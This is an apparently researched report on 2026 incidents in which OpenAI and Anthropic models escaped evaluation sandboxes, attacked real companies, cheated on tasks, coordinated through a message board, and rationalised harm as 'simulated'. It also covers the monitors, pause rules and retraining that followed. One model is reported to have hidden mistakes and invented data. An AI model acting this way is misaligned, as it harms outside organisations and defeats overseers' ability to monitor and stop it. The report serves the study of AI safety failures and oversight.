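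The evaluation itself added pressure. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible, though some of the 198 may just be very difficult. OpenAI could have used its own results to identify the suspicious tasks before July.

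Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. In some runs, OpenAI allowed far more reasoning than customers can get. Longer reasoning gave an agent stuck on a hopeless task more time to try things it should not have.

Impossible tasks explain only part of the agents' behavior. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. After reading about ExploitGym online, they concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer, so some kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so continuing did not improve their scores.

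The agents also influenced each other. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". The refusals show that the model had some restraint, but it was not reliable enough to stop the group.

### The same monitoring for every research system

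Before July, OpenAI had monitors reading its models' chains of thought in many frontier training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but it had not switched them on for the evaluations in this incident. Changing their alert threshold would therefore have made no difference.

OpenAI first extended this coverage. By late August, it required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as Sol could use tools. It was also introducing what it calls a common monitoring baseline, so that every research system records logins and permissions, network traffic and administrative changes in a consistent way.

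In this phrase, "baseline" means a minimum standard of monitoring, though elsewhere in this account it means a record of normal activity. That record depends on the minimum standard, because staff can't compare two research systems or say what is normal across both if only one logs network traffic.

Before building that record of normal activity, OpenAI would have to remove the misconduct from its logs, as the chatbot company did with its jailbreak conversations. Agents first wrote an unexpected file to the package service on 20 April, and responders did not clear them out until late July, so the logs from those three months contain a great deal of misconduct.

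Hacking evaluations are also harder to monitor because attacks are normal in them. A count of suspicious actions would be high in every run, whether or not an agent misbehaved. A more useful monitor would record which program each agent is permitted to attack and treat everything else as out of bounds. The alert of 27 June would then have been clear, because no agent had been assigned the package service as a target.

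### When to stop an experiment

The second change is to how OpenAI responds to alerts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, the system pages security and research staff. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

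This rule lowers the amount of evidence people need before they stop an experiment, but it doesn't change the score at which a detector raises an alert. Responders now need a reason to let a run continue, which they could previously do by default.

The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. If the new rule had applied to that alert, the deadline for a pause would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

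On 27 June, the outcome would have depended on how staff understood "false". The activity was real, so a strict reading would have required a pause. But someone who thought network scanning was normal in a hacking test might have dismissed the alert as false and let the run continue. OpenAI is therefore also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which responders saw in June.

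An hour may still be too long in the last stage of an attack. On 11 July, agents shared Hugging Face's credentials on their message board just 29 minutes after uploading a harmful file to the company. The rule can prevent such damage only if a monitor catches the agents while they are still trying to get out.

False alarms limit how widely OpenAI can apply the rule. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, which summarises an October post by the company, reports that only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at any hour, because there are too many false alarms to do this for every kind of work. Responders handle most other alerts during working hours. Taken literally, this policy excludes evaluations, where the July incident began, from round-the-clock response. The delay also matters because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends.

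Automatic shutdown would reduce the dependence on someone being awake to respond. OpenAI said in August that it was working on a way to end evaluations when nobody answers a page, and according to Diario TI it was still working on a similar safeguard in October. The harm from a mistaken shutdown depends on how much it stops. The chatbot company, for example, could suspend its email agent only for the customer whose mailbox triggered an alert, which is a much easier decision than switching it off for everyone.

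### Training against each behaviour

The third change was to training. OpenAI aimed new data and rewards at the behaviours that it had found in the transcripts.

| Behaviour in July | New training |
|---|---|
| Cheating, or persisting with a broken or impossible task | Graders judge how the agent worked, and reward it for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely |
| Accepting instructions from other agents | Training tasks teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions |
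| Drifting away from the assigned task | Long tasks require the agent to stay within its permissions, even when it finds exposed credentials or meets persuasive agents |

OpenAI is also adding material about unauthorised access and destructive actions to the earlier stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. During reinforcement learning, the severity level of bad behaviour will determine whether staff contain the model immediately, correct the problem during the run or correct it before the next run.

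The last part, a threshold for intervening during training, is probably the most important for future incidents. In May and June, training continued while agents were using the message board and the forbidden internet access, so the model could learn from both. Such a threshold would have given staff a chance to interrupt training before it produced the model that attacked Hugging Face.

An agent that is rewarded for stopping when a task is impossible may learn to falsely call hard tasks impossible. This is difficult to police because OpenAI doesn't know how many of the 198 unsolved tasks have a solution. The graders would need a mix of tasks that people have confirmed are broken and difficult tasks that people have solved.

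The new training tasks also closely resemble the incident, so they may improve behaviour only in similar situations, as Kutasov and colleagues' near-copies did. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not look like this one and says it prioritises general methods. In August it was still building much of the new training and gave no results showing how far the training carries over to other situations.

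OpenAI also has to limit how it uses its monitors in training. A model that loses reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct can learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct, as OpenAI has observed in earlier research. Diario TI reports that the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example, and keeps the example in the training data. This avoids training models to evade the monitors, but an agent may still receive a reward for behaviour that a monitor has caught. OpenAI has to rely on its separate graders, or on people who pause the run, to prevent that.

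### Testing the changes

OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions of a commercial product instead of the lighter setup used for research. This suggests that some of the danger came from how OpenAI ran its evaluations, and that clearer instructions could help with little effort.

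The experiment tested safeguards that OpenAI already had, not the new training. A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because it would still leave about seven of the 700 agents in the attack, and in July a single agent's discovery helped many others.

In August, OpenAI said that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. It gave more exact figures in October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, replaying the recorded activity triggered an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. The two accounts are consistent, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it had already used to improve its monitors.

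OpenAI believes responders could then have stopped the agents well before they could reach external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. This is hard to reconcile with the August report's timeline. Agents were on the internet about 76 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face. About 44 hours before obtaining those secrets, they had broken into an application another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform. If the alert came only slightly more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach, it came after both events. OpenAI may have counted from a later escape, on 9 July, or the true warning time may have been much longer than 30 hours.

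A new incident in September gave better evidence. During training, a model found another way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October.

The improved monitoring worked on an incident that came after the update, at least for behaviour of the same general kind. The route out was new, and nobody had chosen the case to suit the monitors. The improved isolation failed, because a model got out again despite two months of work on the sandboxes. The pause also differs markedly from the response on 27 June, when staff knew about similar activity and let the evaluation run.

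Still, this is only one case, and monitors that caught only half of such escapes would have had an even chance of catching it. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October post gives no detection rates.

On 16 September, OpenAI published six further cases of related behaviour in other models, alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes one model that found an exposed key online, used it without permission and then invented earnings figures. Other models communicated between training environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Sol included instructions to hide mistakes and make up missing data in about 2% of the summaries it wrote for itself during training.

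OpenAI says these are individual examples and do not measure how common misbehaviour is. Still, they suggest that retraining only the July research model would have been too narrow a response. Under the new framework, the company aims to publish a case within six business days of it being ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs closer examination. Cases involving other companies can take longer.

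### What OpenAI's account leaves out

The August documents say much more about the agents than about the people monitoring them. They record that a team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but not whom the team told or why training continued. OpenAI says it is reviewing this separately. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says they "should have".

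This gap matters because the remedy depends on the cause. If the team in May had no one to report to, clearer escalation rules would help. If it reported the problem and a manager decided the experiment was too valuable to stop, those rules might make little difference. A developer that wants to learn from its own incidents should therefore record who decided not to act, and why, while people still remember.

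METR and Redwood Research provided some independent evidence about OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot exercise that ended in August. They found gaps in its coverage, but they tested it before OpenAI expanded it. OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential from their published summary. An equally independent test of the expanded version would be more useful than another replay.

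ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others in the industry to study. Other developers could use such records to test their own monitors. This would still be a replay of a past attack, but on systems that OpenAI had not tuned.

The outside critics disagree about what most needs fixing. Horatau mainly blames security operations, arguing that better isolation could have prevented the episode whatever the model was inclined to do. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argues that better safeguards will not be enough as models improve, and that developers must fix the training that produces this behaviour, which nobody yet knows how to do. The post cites UK AI Security Institute tests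 in which Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%.

OpenAI had an earlier warning of this kind when another internal model repeatedly worked around its restrictions, so the company took it offline and added safeguards before using it again. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised this response but warned against patching one problem after another without dealing with the underlying cause.

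The record partly supports both views. Proper isolation would have protected Hugging Face in July, even from a badly trained model, and a developer can improve isolation now. But the July repair failed within two days and a model got out again in September, so relying on isolation would be unwise while training continues to reward agents for getting around it.

### Changes by November

By November OpenAI had moved from blocking particular routes to removing internet access more generally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. In August the company had still allowed some research to fetch live pages, case by case. The newer approach doesn't require anyone to predict which route an agent will try next, but it works only if the models really can't reach the internet,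 and OpenAI had also intended the July sandboxes to be isolated.

OpenAI now tests the barrier by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents it has isolated them from. This is a much better test than checking that the July routes remain closed. However, similar models may all overlook the same gap, a weakness shared by automated testers for prompt injection.

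OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of frontier models that involve tools. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company says these requirements slow its releases, and it names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has held back.

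OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists Control Room, a tool announced on 9 November for tracking and stopping AI workloads. It appears to be the shutdown system the company promised in August. If so, responders who receive an alert like the one on 27 June should be able to stop every evaluation of the same type at once, without first finding where each one is running.

In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described how the company combines fixed tests for known risks with monitoring and audits that search for new problems. The new ExploitGym measurement is one of the fixed tests, so OpenAI will need the monitoring and audits to find new kinds of failure.

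## Anthropic after its models reached real systems during tests

Two days after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

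On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which staff had found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic's first search had missed a whole set of test runs with internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal work. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents and no others as serious.

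Finding known incidents again is a replay test, so it doesn't show how many unknown ones the search would miss. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and Anthropic later found, when testing its monitors, that one Claude model can accept another Claude model's excuses.

### What happened in the tests

In all four incidents, Claude was taking a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the exercises. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look. Like OpenAI, Anthropic runs such tests without its usual filters against hacking.

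| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Lost access to its target, then broke into an outside organisation's system | Tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
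| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Internal research model | Lost access to its target, then broke into an unrelated company's system | Decided that the internet was a replica, but stopped when it recognised a real company |

A fifth incident occurred in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own testing of Mythos 5 from 25 to 28 July, just after Anthropic had halted its cybersecurity tests. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run it tried to trick a software developer into accepting malicious code, but the developer refused. Sealing the test environment would have prevented the other four incidents,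 but it could not be the remedy here because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access for the test.

### Immediate changes

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes its first repairs. The company had been relying largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and added several safeguards before resuming either.

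One is a classifier that watches for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic monitored only some high-risk tests in real time and mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterwards.

Staff also ran automated monitors over recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find several configuration errors that models had used, though none caused outside damage. Anthropic moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation and has been using unreleased models to look for remaining weaknesses.

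Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of rules. By default, a cybersecurity test should have no internet access, and the evaluator should verify this before every test. The evaluator should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and monitor each run with a detector that can distinguish systems that are in bounds from those that aren't. If the model goes out of bounds, the detector should alert a person and end the run.

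Under the rules, evaluators should also write "You should not access the internet" in the instructions rather than "You do not have internet access". The prohibition remains clear even if the isolation fails, whereas a model that was told it has no access and then finds that it does has a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be simulated.

### Which monitors would have raised an alert

In September Anthropic reported that its new real-time classifiers reliably caught the behaviour in records of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Anthropic had built the classifiers in response to these incidents, so catching this behaviour is a minimum requirement. Anthropic did not give a false positive rate.

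The misuse filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, before Claude had done anything wrong. The filters were probably reacting to the instructions, which described a hacking exercise, so they would presumably also have stopped most runs in which Claude behaved well. Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests because they raise too many alerts.

Results for auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions, and for an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, depended heavily on the model.

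| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but only because the model described the harm it had caused |

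Auto mode may have performed poorly on the research model because the attack looked like an ordinary exercise, which Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block. OpenAI's staff may have dismissed the 27 June alert for the same reason. A list of permitted targets would help in both cases.

The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 for a different reason. The model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor, itself a Claude model, treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half of the actions. But removing the reasoning from every transcript would have hidden the research model's incident, where the monitor flagged only the reasoning. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and alert staff if either run flags a problem, though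 this would produce more false alarms.

### Motivated reasoning and recklessness

In July Anthropic had judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a mismatch between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. Claude wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic took this as what the model believed. Anthropic was also cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real company.

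By 31 August Anthropic had identified two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in a way that lets it carry on with the task, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both before. In one business simulation, for example, Fable 5 justified fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical.

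As of August, Anthropic had not established how far the models had realized they were on the real internet, whether they had knowingly ignored the signs, or whether motivated reasoning explained why some failed to stop. It also acknowledged that the false statement about internet access had probably contributed.

The September assessment used a more direct method. Researchers restarted a model from a point in the record, changed what it saw, and counted how often it took the same action. They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results of its actions, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task. Anthropic now calls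 this "biased reasoning" and says its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong.

Recognising that the internet was real was not enough to stop Mythos 5. Researchers reran the test from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When they gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which it said so rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. When they told it that it had reached a live system on the public internet, it never published the software by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

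A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if the model read it immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic thinks the model's recent actions create a kind of momentum. It reported a similar effect in October, when it assessed the AISI incident. According to Infobae's account of those experiments, adding a warning about harm to real people to the model's notes before the attack cut the chance that the model would begin it from 83% to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of reruns, or 5% when researchers added proof that it was dealing with real developers.

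This supports stating the limits in the instructions from the start. It also suggests that a single statement may become less effective over a run of nearly 2,000 actions, as in the Mythos 5 incident, so the evaluator also needs a monitor that can end the run.

The research model's decision to stop was weak evidence of progress, because when researchers reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when the instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. A working exit command might well have prevented the January incident too, since the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to use one and failed.

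Opus 4.7's behaviour depended mainly on what it was told it was permitted to do. It continued to interact with the real company in about 69% of unaltered reruns, and evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access lowered the figure to 23%, and the remaining interaction was mostly harmless reading. An explicit prohibition in the instructions lowered it to zero. Training models only to recognise the real internet would therefore have changed Opus 4.7's behaviour little, because it had already recognised it.

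### Repairing the training tasks

Anthropic had worried about its reinforcement learning environments for months before July. Each environment is a task with automatic scoring, and a flawed one can reward a model for cheating.

In February, staff noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had apparently picked up in environments that did mention one. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved version of the model from before it had learned the behaviour, and changed the environments. Going back to an earlier version is more thorough than training the model to stop, because it removes what the model learned as well as the resulting behaviour. But the longer a problem goes unnoticed, the more training has to be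 discarded.

By spring Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs were accidentally using the model's chain of thought in training, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and every repaired environment had to pass a new check before staff could use it again.

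During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from opportunities to cheat to tasks that didn't work. The figure excludes any undetected flaws in the other environments, and Anthropic admits that some flaws still get past its checks.

In July, Anthropic also paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for human review or an improved detector.

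### When reviewers dismiss a real problem

Anthropic's monitors had flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training. OpenAI's detector had also worked on 27 June.

This finding affects how a developer should set an alert threshold. Developers normally calculate precision from reviewers' verdicts, so a monitor looks worse than it is when reviewers dismiss real flaws. Suppose the chatbot company's monitor flags 200 training environments, of which 120 are really flawed. Reviewers confirm 80 of the flawed environments but dismiss the other 40, along with the 80 sound ones. The monitor's measured precision is then 40%, although its true precision is 60%.

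| | According to the reviewers | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed environments | 80 | 120 |
| False alarms | 120 | 80 |
| Precision | 40% | 60% |

Suppose the company wants at least half of its alerts to be correct. The detector already meets that target, but the company could wrongly conclude from its records that it should raise the threshold. Reviewers would then miss more flawed environments.

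Reusing the verdicts can spread the damage, because alerts dismissed as false are safe to return to the baseline only if they really were false. If the company retrains the detector on the verdicts, the detector will learn that 40 flawed environments were acceptable. If the company calibrates the threshold on the dismissed cases, those 40 will push the threshold up, as undetected attacks in a baseline do.

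The company should therefore measure its reviewers' error rate before it changes the threshold. A second reviewer could check a random 30 of the 120 dismissed flags without seeing the first verdicts. On average, ten would be flawed, which would suggest about 40 mistakes in total. With a sample that small, the estimate could easily be off by half, but it would be enough to show that the verdicts are unreliable. After a training run, staff could also check whether a model had cheated in the dismissed environments. Neither check measures recall. To measure it, staff would have to inspect environments that the monitor never flagged.

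Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The detector's threshold stays the same, but reviewers will need stronger evidence to overrule it. OpenAI's rule on pausing experiments takes the same approach. Reviewers will probably send back more environments for repairs they don't need. Anthropic hasn't said how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed, so it is hard to judge how much difference the stricter criteria will make.

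### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

To find out how flawed environments can affect a model, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real ones. In each, either a model had cheated during at least one earlier training run or a quality review had found that cheating was possible.

They then placed the model in simulated situations based partly on the AISI incident and the attack on Hugging Face. Another language model simulated the result of every action, so nothing the model did could affect a real system. For comparison, the researchers also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before the extra training and on several of Anthropic's publicly available models.

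The model trained on the flawed environments tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the imaginary company. In other tests it was willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. None of the comparison models misbehaved to the same degree.

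In September, Anthropic gave figures for one scenario in which the model could complete an exercise only by attacking a simulated version of Hugging Face. An Opus 4.8 variant that Anthropic had trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs, with an uncertainty range of roughly 26% to 52%, which is about what 50 runs would give. None of the eight production models, including Mythos 5, attacked it. If each production model was run about 50 times, zero attacks would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

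Anthropic's experiment makes it more plausible that faulty rewards, not just growing ability, led OpenAI's agents to probe their surroundings. The model had much the same underlying abilities before and after the extra training, and the scenario used deliberately simple attacks to test willingness rather than skill.

The result is weaker evidence about how much ordinary training contributes. The researchers concentrated 80 known flaws in one course of training, whereas a production run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones. A model trained for as long on repaired versions of the same 80 tasks would be a better comparison than one with no extra training. Anthropic's August summary doesn't mention such a model. The result also doesn't explain the July incidents. Mythos 5 attacked real systems but never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, so its misconduct may have had other causes.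 Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of these problems.

### A detector inside the training process

As with OpenAI's monitors, a detector's output should not be used directly as a training reward, because the model may learn to avoid detection. Anthropic altered its new real-time classifier for use in RL environments with this in mind, but hasn't said what it changed or whether the change worked.

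Anthropic could check whether a model has learned to avoid a detector by keeping a second, quite different detector out of training. If the first detector raised steadily fewer alerts while the second raised as many as before, staff would have reason to suspect that the model had learned to avoid the first.

### The training that Mythos 5 did not receive

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but the September assessment offers two partial explanations.

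The first concerns simulated training tasks. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that a website or program was not real. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks whose intended solution was missing. The model was right that the websites were simulated, but it may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. The behaviour became less common during training, so the rewards don't seem to have consistently encouraged it.

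Anthropic had also built a few training environments in which a task was impossible for a legitimate reason and the only rewarded response was to accept this. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the environments made a model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

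This was another warning that people dismissed as noise. They compared the results with the usual variation between runs, but the tests were too imprecise to distinguish a harmful change from a random one. When a decision affects how a powerful model will behave, a developer could repeat the tests until it can tell the two apart.

Anthropic later went back to a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it with a broader set of these environments. It tested the model on 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, some of them similar to the incidents. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Because both versions were trained from the same starting point, comparing them provides better evidence than comparing different models. The test doesn't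 show how far the improvement would extend beyond these scenarios.

The environments teach a model to accept failure in many kinds of task, so they are closer to the broad training data in the blackmail research than to near-copies. Anthropic also tested its models on sandbox boundaries in ordinary software work, outside hacking exercises.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to cross a sandbox boundary in other work |
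|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests, though the progress is clearer on sandbox boundaries. On the hacking exercise, they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, both of which had attacked real systems in earlier tests.

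An automated tester was trying to provoke the models, so the rates don't estimate how often they would misbehave in normal use. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in the exercise, they always wrote first, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Anthropic can't tell from this whether they would behave better with real targets. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.

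Anthropic has made these scenarios a standard part of its tests before release. None of its earlier tests had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. Anthropic expects that its tests still have other gaps and is adding tests with thousands of turns and with several agents working together.

### METR's reviews

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so they can trace misconduct to its source.

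Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, covers an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. In July, Anthropic also mentioned letting METR run the models. Access to training data would matter just as much, because Anthropic's search for a root cause was inconclusive.

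METR published related work in October and November. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

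On 5 November METR published findings on the speed of Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes these findings as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR believes Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. METR cautioned that its estimate might hold only for well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's redactions make the details hard to check.

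If the estimate is right, it affects the repair of training environments, because faster development will give Anthropic's reviewers more environments to check, and probably less time for each flag, unless Anthropic expands its review at the same rate. The reviewers had already fallen behind in the spring, when they were wrongly dismissing some of the flags they did examine.
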